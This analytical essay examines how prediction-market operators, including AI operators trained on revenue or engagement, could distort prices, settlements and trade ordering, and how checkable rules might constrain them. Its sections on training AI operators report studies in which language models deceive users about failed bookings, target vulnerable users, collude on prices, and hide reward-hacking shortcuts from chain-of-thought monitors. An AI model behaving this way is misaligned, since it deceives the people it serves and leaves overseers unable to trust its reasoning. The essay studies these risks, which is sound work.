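The operator chooses the reference group, and that choice can determine the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that a policy has a 10% chance of causing a shortage, and expects one panel's median to be 10% and another's to be 30%. If she is paid by a quadratic score against the second panel's median, reporting 10% would lose her 4 cents of each dollar, so she reports 30%. An operator that wanted a higher number could get it by choosing the second panel, without breaking a rule or misreporting a result. No later event would contradict that result, so the operator has more discretion than in a market, where outsiders can at least compare the ruling with what happened.

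Participants can also distort the results by agreeing on what to report. Lehmann finds the evidence for these mechanisms sparse and weak overall and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay.

UMA's vote resembles output agreement. There is no outside answer to check votes against, so the result of the vote has to serve as the answer. A voter who wants to keep her tokens should vote for whatever she expects to win, even if she reads the question differently.

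### Wording, arbiters and appeals

Steptoe advises operators to define key terms, name the evidence they will use and consider unusual cases before trading opens. Precise wording prevents the operator from choosing a definition after seeing who would benefit. Kalshi has an AI agent, Harrison, that tests contract wording, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*.

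Defining a contract's terms doesn't settle disputes about facts. Kalshi's contract had defined "performing", and the argument was over whether Cardi B had sung. Wen and colleagues asked AI models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The best model got 57% right, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from unclear or changing events, though the result may also reflect the models' limits. Naming a source in advance lets anyone who can influence the source influence how the question is settled, as the Bitcoin traders did.

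An outside arbiter prevents the operator from making the ruling itself, provided the operator can't replace an arbiter whose rulings it dislikes. But the arbiter may have its own interests. A UMA voter who also held contracts in the disputed market, for example, would be in Alice's position. Kota explains that UMA intends buying a voting majority to cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting a ruling, but the possible gain grows as the markets grow. In June 2026, UMA's process had to handle a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" under a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

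Appeals help only if someone independent hears them and customers can afford to bring them. Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee, which handles ambiguous cases, is part of Kalshi. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $3,700 loss, but thousands of customers with similar losses could share the cost of a lawsuit. Steptoe recommends that operators require individual arbitration and have customers waive class actions. That would reduce the operator's legal risk by removing one of the few outside checks on its rulings.

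Published evidence lets outsiders look for patterns across many rulings. Dai and colleagues could trace profits to particular accounts because Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain. To detect a biased operator in the same way, researchers would need to know what evidence the operator used for each ruling and who gained from it, including any of the operator's affiliates.

For questions that are expensive to verify, an operator could have independent experts check a random sample. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when a report has only some chance of being scored against the truth. If experts check one question in ten, the operator can pay ten times as much on those and nothing on the rest, which leaves the average reward unchanged. Someone other than the operator would have to draw the sample, and the method would still fail for a catastrophe that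 left nobody able to pay.

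## Training an AI operator on revenue or engagement

Most of the bookmakers and exchanges in the earlier examples had managers who knew what they were doing. An AI operator could produce the same distortions without anyone at the company wanting them. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train a program to act, needs only a numerical reward. The program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. If the reward is revenue, accuracy affects what the program learns only where it affects revenue.

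### A learner with three settings

Othman and Sandholm's dealer knows that an event has a 60% chance and faces traders whose beliefs centre on 50%. Suppose a company lets a program choose among three pairs of quotes for the dealer, and the program at first uses each pair a third of the time. After each round of many similar questions, it multiplies its chance of choosing each pair by the average profit that pair earned, then rescales the chances to add up to 100%.

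| Bid and ask | Midpoint | Average profit per trader | Chance at the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 and 61 | 60 | 1.0 cents | 33% | 11% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 52 and 62 | 57 | 5.3 cents | 33% | 57% | 84% | over 99% |
| 46 and 62 | 54 | 3.0 cents | 33% | 32% | 15% | under 1% |

The first pair has the correct midpoint but earns the least, so the program has almost stopped using it after three rounds. The third pair shifts the price too far and attracts few sellers. The program settles on the second pair, which is the profit-maximizing pair from the earlier model, although nobody told it that its customers were wrong. Practical training methods change the program more gradually, but in the same direction.

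Each round has to be large, because the profit on one question is mostly luck. A contract bought at 52 cents gains 48 cents or loses 52. The program would need about 700 questions at each setting to tell the second pair from the first with reasonable confidence. Levitt's football bookmaker gains much less from shading, about 0.4 cents per one-dollar bet. A program that used only its own profits would need about 12,500 games at each setting, so comparing two settings would take about 100 NFL seasons. It could learn far sooner if it also tracked how bettors split their money. An exchange that lists millions of markets has plenty of data with or without that information.

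The same process applies to fees, account limits or the order of questions on a home page. It can also favour accuracy, because an LMSR operator loses less on average if it opens a market at its honest forecast. A program trained on the market's profits and losses would probably learn to do that.

Training on engagement can reward price movements unrelated to news. Suppose customers open the app whenever a price moves by 10 points. If a price always reflects the best available information, the squares of its changes add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the opening price. That is 0.25 for a price that opens at 50%, and each 10-point move adds 0.01, so the price makes 25 such moves on average before it reaches 0 or 100%. To raise that average, the program would have to move the price without news. It might instead learn to feature questions on which news arrives often, which would not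 distort any price.

### Immediate and long-run revenue

The learner in the table counts only the profit from its current trade. A company may prefer to train on revenue over weeks or months. The usual method multiplies revenue that arrives k days later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only today's revenue counts. With γ = 0.9, an extra dollar on every later day is worth $9 today.

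An AI operator trained on a long-run reward can profit by changing what customers believe. Suppose, in Hegarty and Whelan's model of a bookmaker with market power, that an underdog has a 20% chance of winning and customers' estimates of that chance range from 10% to 30%. The most profitable price for a ticket that pays $1 if the underdog wins is then 24.5 cents, and the bookmaker earns 5.1 cents for each customer who considers a $1 bet. If the estimates ranged from 5% to 35%, customers would still be right on average, but the most profitable price would rise to 26.5 cents and the profit per customer to 6.9 cents.

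Suppose the bookmaker's app can widen beliefs in this way by showing stories about people who won on longshots. The stories take up space that would have earned 5 cents per customer that day, but their effect lasts. A program with γ = 0 counts only the 5-cent loss, so it doesn't show them. If γ = 0.9, the program also counts a later gain of 1.9 cents a day, worth about 17 cents, so it shows the stories. The underdog's price then moves a further 2 cents from the truth.

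An operator can also earn more by changing who trades. The bookmaker in the earlier ticket example breaks even when informed bettors buy 20 of every 100 tickets. If half of the informed bettors left, it would earn 80 cents on the remaining 90 tickets. A program that can't close accounts could still drive these bettors away, for example by filling their screens with questions that don't interest them.

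However, a long horizon can also improve accuracy. Das and Magdon-Ismail's monopolist accepted early losses to learn the value of a contract because it expected to trade for a long time. Customers who discover that an operator's prices are misleading may leave, and only a program that counts later revenue would respond to that. The strength of this incentive depends largely on whether the customers who notice bad prices are the ones the operator wants to keep.

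Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices for one of two competing firms. Their price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The model trained against a rival that undercut it. When it was rewarded only for the current period's profit, its index was 0.05. When it was also rewarded for later profits, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it learned to match the rival's price cuts, and its index was 1.16.

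Those figures come from one training run of each kind, and the long-run result varied. The model's response made a 10% price cut unprofitable for its competitor in only four of nine runs. Counting later profits made little difference when the model trained against copies of itself, with an index of 0.06 compared with 0.00. The copies never undercut one another systematically, so the model had nothing to learn from counting later profits.

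What the programs learned in the experiment also depended on what they tried. A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned more, but none of the language models learned to start one, because they rarely tried it. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the model learned them, though mostly in situations like the forced ones. An AI operator could similarly miss a profitable distortion for a long time, then adopt it after an engineer added a new setting or encouraged more experimentation.

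### Which variables a reward makes worth controlling

Before training, a company could check which parts of its market a given reward would give the system a reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a method that uses a causal influence diagram and needs no numbers. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for whatever else matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

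Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every best policy, the decision's effect on X changes the average reward. The comparison gives X the value it would have had under a different decision and keeps the actual decision's other effects the same. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

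For an operator whose reward is betting revenue, the rule gives these results.

| Variable | Do the operator's settings affect it? | Does it affect revenue? | Can there be an incentive to control it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posted price | Yes | Yes, through the bets people make | Yes |
| Who trades | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What traders believe | Yes, through what the app shows them | Yes | Yes |
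| Recorded outcome | Only if the operator makes the ruling | Yes, if it takes the other side of bets | Only if both hold |
| The event itself | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
| Accuracy of the posted price | Yes | Only if customers or sponsors respond to it | Only in that case |

The diagram should also include the operator's own estimate of the event, which it observes before setting a price. Everitt and colleagues' test for the value of information is whether an observation can give the system more information about its reward. The estimate passes, because a bookmaker that knows the true chance can shade its prices more profitably. A revenue-trained system would therefore have reason to forecast well in private, even if it had no reason to publish the forecast.

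Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove an incentive, using the example of a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for each click. The program can increase its reward by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. The program can then still increase its reward by choosing posts users would like, but not by changing their opinions.

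A company could similarly reward an AI operator for the revenue that its original customers would have produced, as predicted by a model that the company fits once and doesn't update. The operator would no longer gain by showing stories about longshot winners. It would still shade its prices, because the original customers had biases too and the posted price still affects the predicted revenue. The method also fails if the model's training data already reflects the operator's influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops the same approach for what it calls delicate state, the parts of the world that a system shouldn't manipulate.

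The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. Accuracy may affect revenue through reputation at every exchange, but too weakly to matter at most of them. Whoever draws the diagram must also know what affects what. The rule also ignores side effects. For example, shading that earns money from fans may drive informed traders away even when the program isn't rewarded for driving them away.

### Shifts in the population that nobody rewarded

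Training an operator only on immediate reward can fail to stop it from reshaping its customers, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's inputs that the program itself causes, such as a change in who uses a service. They call an incentive hidden if the program would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. Training only on immediate reward is supposed to hide the incentive to cause such shifts, because the benefit arrives later.

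They tested this with a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's score. A program that maximizes only its current-round score should always defect, and programs with ordinary training almost always did.

Adding population-based training changed the results. This method runs many copies of a learner at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, with slightly varied training settings. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although each one still trained only on immediate reward. A copy that happened to cooperate did better over the whole interval, so the selection step kept it.

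A company could produce the same effect without this algorithm. Suppose it trains ten versions of an operator on same-day revenue, gives each its own group of customers for three months, and keeps the version that earned the most. If one version happens to show stories about longshot winners, its customers' beliefs widen and its revenue rises. The company then adopts that version, although it never rewarded any of the ten for changing beliefs.

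Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's successor collected the benefit of its investment. This reduced the rate of cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most cases, but the rate stayed as high as 20% for some small populations. A company could do something similar by reassigning customers to different versions every day.

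The remedy of moving the learners around worked less well in a more realistic simulation and did not solve the problem. In this simulation, a program recommended news articles, and each recommendation changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the program's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The audience usually ended up with only one type of user.

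In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, a program's measured accuracy rose partly because its users became easier to predict. An operator could likewise improve its record by keeping customers who trade on easy questions and losing those who trade on hard ones. The simulation can't show how easily a real audience would shift, because Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users into it.

Even without selection among copies, a program can mistakenly learn to value later rewards. Q-learning, a common method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs of the game, despite having γ = 0. A program that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when scores are high anyway, so the program overestimates the value of cooperating. An operator that rarely changed its settings could make the same error by crediting today's price with customers that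 last month's prices attracted.

### Language models trained to please an audience

In an early experiment, a language model trained on user feedback learned to deceive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model now far behind the best, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

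Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to talk users out of the trip. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data in one task, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

In another task, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. A bookmaker that offers different odds or promotions to different customers could learn to do the same. If it showed 2% of its customers prices 20 points wrong and everyone else its honest forecast, its average quadratic score would fall by 0.0008, slightly less than if it showed everyone a price 3 points wrong. An exchange with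 a single order book has less scope for this, because everyone sees the same price.

Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, and found no significant increase in harm compared with training over one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is only weak evidence that long-run rewards are safe.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to compete for customers, votes and attention by writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In each contest, 20 simulated people chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and the model trained on the winning messages. In the version below, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims.

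| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

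Rates of harmful behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all the harms measured, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. But many of the increases were small. Qwen's false sales claims rose from about 9 to 13 in a test set of 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. The clearest increase was in false claims in its social media posts, from about 17 to 49. Llama became more popular on the same task while making fewer false claims, so training for attention does not always reward falsehood.

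The simulated audiences seem to resemble real ones in some respects. When El and Zou asked people to choose between Llama's product descriptions, participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. But that test measured popularity, and none of the participants had money at stake on whether a description was true, whereas traders who lose money on a misleading price have a stronger reason to notice it.

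Research in 2026 has studied settings closer to markets. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested and trained language models as bargaining agents in simulations and found strategic deception. It warns of the same risk when companies train agents to maximize financial gain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews studies of AI agents in marketplaces and finds that their behaviour repeatedly gets worse when honesty is no longer profitable. Most of this work concerns agents that trade on a platform rather than the program that runs it.

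### Market makers trained on profit

No published experiment appears to have trained an AI on revenue or engagement and then put it in charge of a forecasting market. The AI usually forecasts or trades instead. In *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), Claude models read invented news and report probabilities, and in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, AI agents trade in a market whose rules don't change.

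In the closest experiment, AI was trained to do one of an operator's tasks, market making. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained programs on recorded orders from 417 Polymarket markets, with a reward that depended on profit. Programs rewarded this way often learn to stop quoting. Better-informed traders accept the offers that are worst for the program, so quoting loses money, while doing nothing earns zero.

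Lejmi gave the program more information about recent orders and a wider choice of quotes, including quotes on only one side. To control risk, he capped its holdings and losses instead of subtracting a penalty from its reward, since a penalty would have strengthened the incentive to do nothing. The new program quoted more often and lost less than the older design on market data not used in training. He got the best results by using one program to quote and another to manage risk, once he had carefully divided the reward between them. However, none of the designs made a profit on average, and he trained each only once.

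A program that stops quoting may leave a thin market with no useful price, which harms a forecast differently from shading prices. Lejmi's programs couldn't choose their customers, so withdrawing was their main defence against informed traders. An operator that could cap those traders' accounts would have a more profitable defence. It could also pay somebody else to take the losses, and Polymarket has put $1 million toward rebates for market makers in the kind of contracts Lejmi studied.

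The experiment couldn't reveal any incentive to change the trader pool, because recorded traders send the same orders regardless of new prices or how badly the program treats them. A company that trained its operator on old data would also miss this incentive. It would appear only when the program kept learning from live customers, or when the company began choosing versions by how much they had earned.

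### Written reasons as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a regulator might try to catch an AI operator shading by reading its reasoning. A line such as "raise the price because fans will pay more" would be evidence of shading. Penalizing such reasoning during training may stop the operator from writing it down without stopping the shading.

Google found signs of this in a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%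 to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The run did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

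Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidental training of this kind at another company. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) It warns that observers might see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude from the reasoning that the model did not intend it. It also notes that Anthropic does not rely heavily on written reasoning when assessing risk. A regulator that treated an AI bookmaker's written reasoning as proof of an honest mistake would rely on it much more.

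A model's written reasons can mislead even when training doesn't penalize them. Williams and colleagues never trained on their model's private reasoning, yet after training, the model almost always used that reasoning to justify harmful advice as good for the user. A revenue-trained operator might similarly describe a shaded price as a service to its customers. A regulator that judged agents by their written reasons could also make false accusations, since most of the agents in Tran and Yu's study that wrote about starting price wars never started one.

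Tran and Yu instead tested behaviour directly by copying a running market, forcing one agent to act differently in the copy, keeping the random draws the same, and comparing what its rival did next. An investigator could give two copies of an AI bookmaker the same news about a match, but tell only one that most customers support the home team. If the two posted different prices, and the team's popularity did not help predict the result, the bookmaker would be shading its prices, whatever reasons it wrote down. The investigator would need access to the program, which customers who see only the posted odds do not have.

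## Rules that participants can check

Traders who can't inspect an operator's program can still check part of what it does. A trader who knows the LMSR formula and the current share totals can calculate what her order should cost, but she can't tell whether the trader who raised the price just before her was real. Economists have studied this problem mainly in auctions, where a seller can cheat by inventing a bid.

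### Deviations with an innocent explanation

The standard theory comes from *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020). An auctioneer promises to follow certain rules and then deals with each bidder privately. Each bidder sees only his own conversation with her, whether he won, and what he paid. The auctioneer may make any "safe deviation" from the rules, meaning one that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation for what he saw. An explanation is innocent if an honest auctioneer could have shown him the same thing had the other bidders valued the item differently. An auction is credible if no safe deviation raises the auctioneer's average revenue.

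Bidders in a second-price auction cannot check that the auctioneer followed the rules. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so his bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, and he does best by bidding what the item is worth to him. Suppose the two highest bids are $100 and $60. The auctioneer should charge $60, but she can invent a bid of $99 and charge that. The winner has no way to show that nobody bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

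In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid. If he bid $60 and the auctioneer charges $61, he knows at once that she cheated. Inventing a higher bid would only lose her the sale, so she can't do better than sell to the highest bidder at his bid. The drawback is that instead of bidding his true value, each bidder has to guess how far below it he can safely bid.

Brokers can cheat in a similar way. Akbarpour and Li describe a broker who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission. The broker can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference, and neither side will notice.

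### Honest, truthful and profitable

Akbarpour and Li asked which revenue-maximizing auctions are credible. Their main results assume that each bidder knows what the item is worth to him, that these values are independent draws from one known distribution, and that only the winner pays. The distribution must also be regular, a technical condition which implies, roughly, that revenue from a fixed price rises to a single peak as the price increases and then falls. Under these conditions, no revenue-maximizing auction has all of these properties:

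- It takes a single round of sealed bids.
- It is truthful, so a bidder does best by revealing his true value whatever the others do.
- It is credible.

The second-price and first-price auctions are both sealed. The second-price auction is truthful but not credible, and the first-price auction is the reverse. The ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is both truthful and credible but can take many rounds. All three need the right reserve price, which is the lowest price the seller will accept.

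An ascending auction is credible because a fake bid might drive away the last real bidder. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the second-last bidder quits at $60. An honest auctioneer sells at $60. If she fakes a bid of $70, there is a 75% chance that the remaining bidder will pay that much, so she earns $52.50 on average. But if there were no reserve price and the second-last bidder quit at $30, pushing the price to $50 would earn her $35.71 on average instead of $30. With a reserve price of $50, which maximizes her revenue, she has nothing to gain from fake bids. Her honesty depends on rules that already earn her as much as any safe deviation could.

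Bidders could try to catch a cheating auctioneer by comparing their bids. Akbarpour and Li show that this makes cheating harder, but a second-price auction becomes credible only if every bidder shares his bid. If even one keeps his bid to himself, the auctioneer can invent a bid and attribute it to him.

### Sealed commitments and public broadcast

With cryptography, a revenue-maximizing auction can be both truthful and credible in only two rounds. In the design from *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020), each bidder first publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters that hides his bid and can later be opened only to that bid. Bidders reveal their bids after everyone has committed. The auctioneer can still enter fake bids, but she has to choose them before she sees the real ones.

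A simple sealed-bid auction lets the auctioneer cheat, because she can submit a fake bid and decide whether to open it after seeing the real ones. In Ferreira and Weinberg's example, one real buyer values the item at $1 or $2 with equal probability, and the reserve price is $1. An honest auctioneer earns $1, but a dishonest one commits to a fake bid of $2. If the buyer reveals $2, she opens the fake bid and charges him $2. If he reveals $1, she leaves it sealed and charges him $1, so she earns $1.50 on average. The auction can't just stop whenever a bid stays sealed, because a real bidder may lose his connection before opening his.

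Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who doesn't open a bid and giving the fine to the winner. With a fine of $1, leaving the fake bid sealed earns the auctioneer nothing, and her average returns to $1. A fine equal to the reserve price is enough whenever very high values are rare, meaning that the tail of the distribution is no heavier than an exponential one. But no fine works for some distributions with heavier tails. If the chance that a buyer's value exceeds x dollars is 1/x, an honest auctioneer earns $1 on average, while one with ten well-chosen fake bids earns at least $9.80. She sets the fake bids so high that she almost never has to pay the fines.

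The auctioneer in this design still carries every message, so she can show different bidders different auctions. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) describes how she could exploit this by hiding bidder A from bidder B, getting A to open his bid, and only then committing to a fake bid against B that is based on A's. In the paper's version, all bidders post their messages on a public channel such as a blockchain, where the auctioneer can add messages but can't delete, delay or change anyone else's. This makes the auction credible for many of the heavier-tailed distributions, though not for the most extreme.

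### Harder tests and human sellers

Two newer papers find that the first-price auction is less secure than it looks. In Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, the seller has a private cost, so bidders don't know what reserve price she should set. In their example, two bidders each value the item at $1 or $2. The seller should set a reserve of $1 if she has no costs and $2 if her costs are 70 cents. A seller with no costs tells the first bidder that the reserve is $1 and receives a bid of $1.67. She then tells the second bidder that the reserve is $2. Half the time he pays it, and otherwise she sells to the first bidder for $1.67, so she averages $1.83. Neither bidder can detect the deception, because each saw only what an honest seller might have shown him.

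Announcing the reserve price publicly makes the first-price auction credible again. An ascending auction doesn't need the announcement, because the seller can always go back to the first bidder and ask him to beat the second. An LMSR operator should likewise announce b and its fees to everyone before trading opens, because if it told traders separately, it could give them different figures.

*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers digital platforms that can't commit to following any rule once they have read what users tell them. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each bids half his value, as he should in a first-price auction. A bid of $30 reveals a value of $60. The platform can then ignore the auction and offer the item at $59, perhaps through another company, and the bidder will accept. Similarly, if a trader told an AI operator, before it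 quoted a price, that she thought Yes had an 80% chance, it could offer her Yes shares at 79 cents.

Human sellers seem to be more honest than these models assume. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2023) ran laboratory auctions with two buyers and one seller, matched anonymously each round so that nobody could build a reputation. In one version, the seller was supposed to charge the winner the lower bid but could charge anything up to the winning bid. In theory, the seller should always charge the full winning bid, and buyers should bid as they would in a first-price auction. Sellers often overcharged, but typically by less than the maximum. Buyers in this version bid about 83% of their values, compared with 74% in a first-price auction and 101% in a second-price auction whose rules the seller couldn't break.

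Dianat and Freer attribute the sellers' restraint to a dislike of breaking rules. When they repeated the experiment without stating any rules, both buyers and sellers moved closer to the first-price prediction. A program trained only on revenue would not have this dislike unless it came from another part of its training, so the theory may describe an AI seller better than a human one.

### An LMSR with a public trade log

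The test in these papers also applies to forecasting markets, though none of them studies one. In an LMSR, as in a second-price auction, a participant's payment depends on what other people did. If the operator keeps the share totals private, it can lie about them.

Suppose b = 100, the price of Yes is 50 cents, and a trader who correctly believes that Yes has an 80% chance wants to buy. The operator tells her that the price is 55 cents. She still buys until the price reaches 80 cents, but she now expects to earn $13.76 instead of $19.27, and the operator saves the difference. She could innocently assume that somebody else had already bought 20 shares. The operator could also tell a seller that the price was 45 cents, like the broker who quotes two prices. If the buyer and seller compared prices, the operator could tell them that a third customer had traded in between.

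A public log of every trade, in order, lets participants detect whether the operator has changed the liquidity parameter b or added a hidden fee. Anyone can start from the opening totals, apply the cost function to each trade and check the charge. They can also calculate b from the log. If a purchase of 10 shares moves the price from 50 to 52.5 cents, b must be about 100.

Participants can check the price only if everything that affects it is in the log. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes an LMSR-style market whose liquidity depends on scores for the evidence that traders submit with their orders. Outsiders could recompute the price if they had the scores, but they would have to trust whoever assigned them.

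With a public log, an operator that wants to show a false price of 55 cents has to record a purchase of 20 shares, perhaps under an invented name. The operator still saves $5.51 when the informed buyer arrives, because its own account has taken part of her profit. But everyone now sees the same price, and a trader who thinks 55 cents is too high can sell.

### The order of trades

An operator that chooses the order in which it executes trades can take money from traders even if it states every charge correctly. Suppose two traders each want 100 Yes shares in the same market, which opens at 50 cents. The first to trade pays $62.01 and the second pays $81.37, so trading first saves $19.36.

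An operator's affiliate can profit at a customer's expense with a sandwich attack. When a customer orders 100 shares at any price, the affiliate first buys 100 shares for $62.01. The customer then pays $81.37 for her shares, and the affiliate sells its own back for $81.37. The affiliate makes $19.36 and holds no shares, so its profit doesn't depend on whether the event happens. All three trades appear in the public log at the correct prices, so checking the prices would not reveal the attack.

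Customers can't verify that an operator follows a rule to execute orders as they arrive. Ferreira and Parkes (2023), in *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules*, point out that messages take time to travel, so an operator can plausibly claim to have received them in a different order. Even if timestamps were honest, somebody with a faster connection could see an order and get their own in ahead of it (*Tight Characterizations of AMM Mechanism Design under Weak Efficiency*, 2026).

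Ferreira and Parkes instead propose rules that anyone can check from the published trades alone. They study blockchain exchanges, where one party assembles each batch of trades and a formula sets the prices. Their Greedy Sequencing Rule compares the current price with the price at the start of the batch:

- If the current price is higher, the next trade must be a sale.
- If it is the same or lower, the next trade must be a purchase.
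- Once only purchases or only sales remain, the operator may order them as it likes.

In the example, the affiliate's purchase raises the price, so its own sale has to come next. That returns the price to 50 cents, and the customer pays $62.01. *CLVR Ordering of Transactions on AMMs* (2024) adds that the rule takes so little computation that anyone can monitor compliance.

Ferreira and Parkes prove that under this rule, for every customer trade in a batch, either the customer gets a price at least as good as if hers had been the only trade, or the operator gains nothing by including it. They also prove that no sequencing rule can remove all of the operator's risk-free profit. A rule can't depend on who owns each trade, because the operator can trade under other names. For any rule, they construct a batch with three customer trades to which the operator adds one purchase and two smaller sales.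 Whatever order the rule produces, one of the purchases costs less than two of the sales together bring in, and the operator profits if those three trades are its own.

These results concern exchanges that trade two assets. A two-outcome LMSR has much the same structure, with Yes shares as one asset and cash as the other, so the guarantee should also hold within a batch. But Ferreira and Parkes assume that a different party assembles each batch, which is reasonable for a blockchain but not for a company that runs its own market. Suppose a batch contains only the affiliate's purchase and the customer's. Since both are purchases, the operator may put the affiliate's first. The affiliate can then sell at the start of the next batch and make the same $19.36, without the operator breaking the rule in either batch.

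An operator could prevent the original sandwich by charging everyone in a batch the same price per share, because the affiliate would then buy and sell at one price and make nothing. Li, Shi and Zhang (2026) show in *A Trilemma in AMM Mechanism Design* that settling a batch all at once avoids Ferreira and Parkes's impossibility result, which applies when the exchange executes trades one by one. But they also prove that no such exchange can simultaneously charge a uniform price, fill every reasonable order that its formula could have filled, and make honest orders everyone's best strategy. Uniform pricing stops people who don't want to trade from profiting, but someone who does want to trade may still gain by placing misleading orders.

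### Testing the operator's powers

The table applies the test to each of the operator's five powers in an LMSR market with a public log, assuming the operator announced the formula, b and the fees before trading opened.

| Power | What anyone can check | What can still have an innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Whether each charge follows from the earlier trades | An invented customer moved the price |
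| Fees and liquidity | Whether the operator kept to the announced figures | Nothing, if the log is complete |
| Own trades | The size and order of each trade | The operator's affiliate made the trade |
| Admission and promotion | Which accounts traded | The operator refused, delayed or discouraged other traders |
| Settlement | Which outcome the operator recorded and what it paid | The operator chose the more profitable reading of unclear evidence |

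**Invented traders.** *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends Akbarpour and Li's impossibility result to an operator that sells computing services to AI agents and other customers. In the paper's computed examples, adjusting customers' payments raised the operator's revenue by at most 0.02% of the value the market created, while inventing a participant raised it by 0.9% to 2.2%. Checks on a public record caught every alteration the researchers tried, but accepted an invented participant once the researchers removed the comparison with a list of registered participants. A forecasting market would likewise need somebody other than the operator to confirm that each account belongs to a separate, independent customer. Without that confirmation, a log can't distinguish affiliate trading from a customer's honest mistake.

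**Refused and delayed orders.** A refused trader knows that the operator turned her away, but she can rarely prove why. The operator might have suspected her of having inside information or failed to verify her identity. Readers of the log don't see her, so they can't distinguish a price that stays at 50 cents because the operator refused every informed trader from one that stays there because nobody knew anything. Delays are even easier to excuse. Ferreira and Parkes note that an operator can deny having received an order, and a malicious customer could falsely claim to have sent one.

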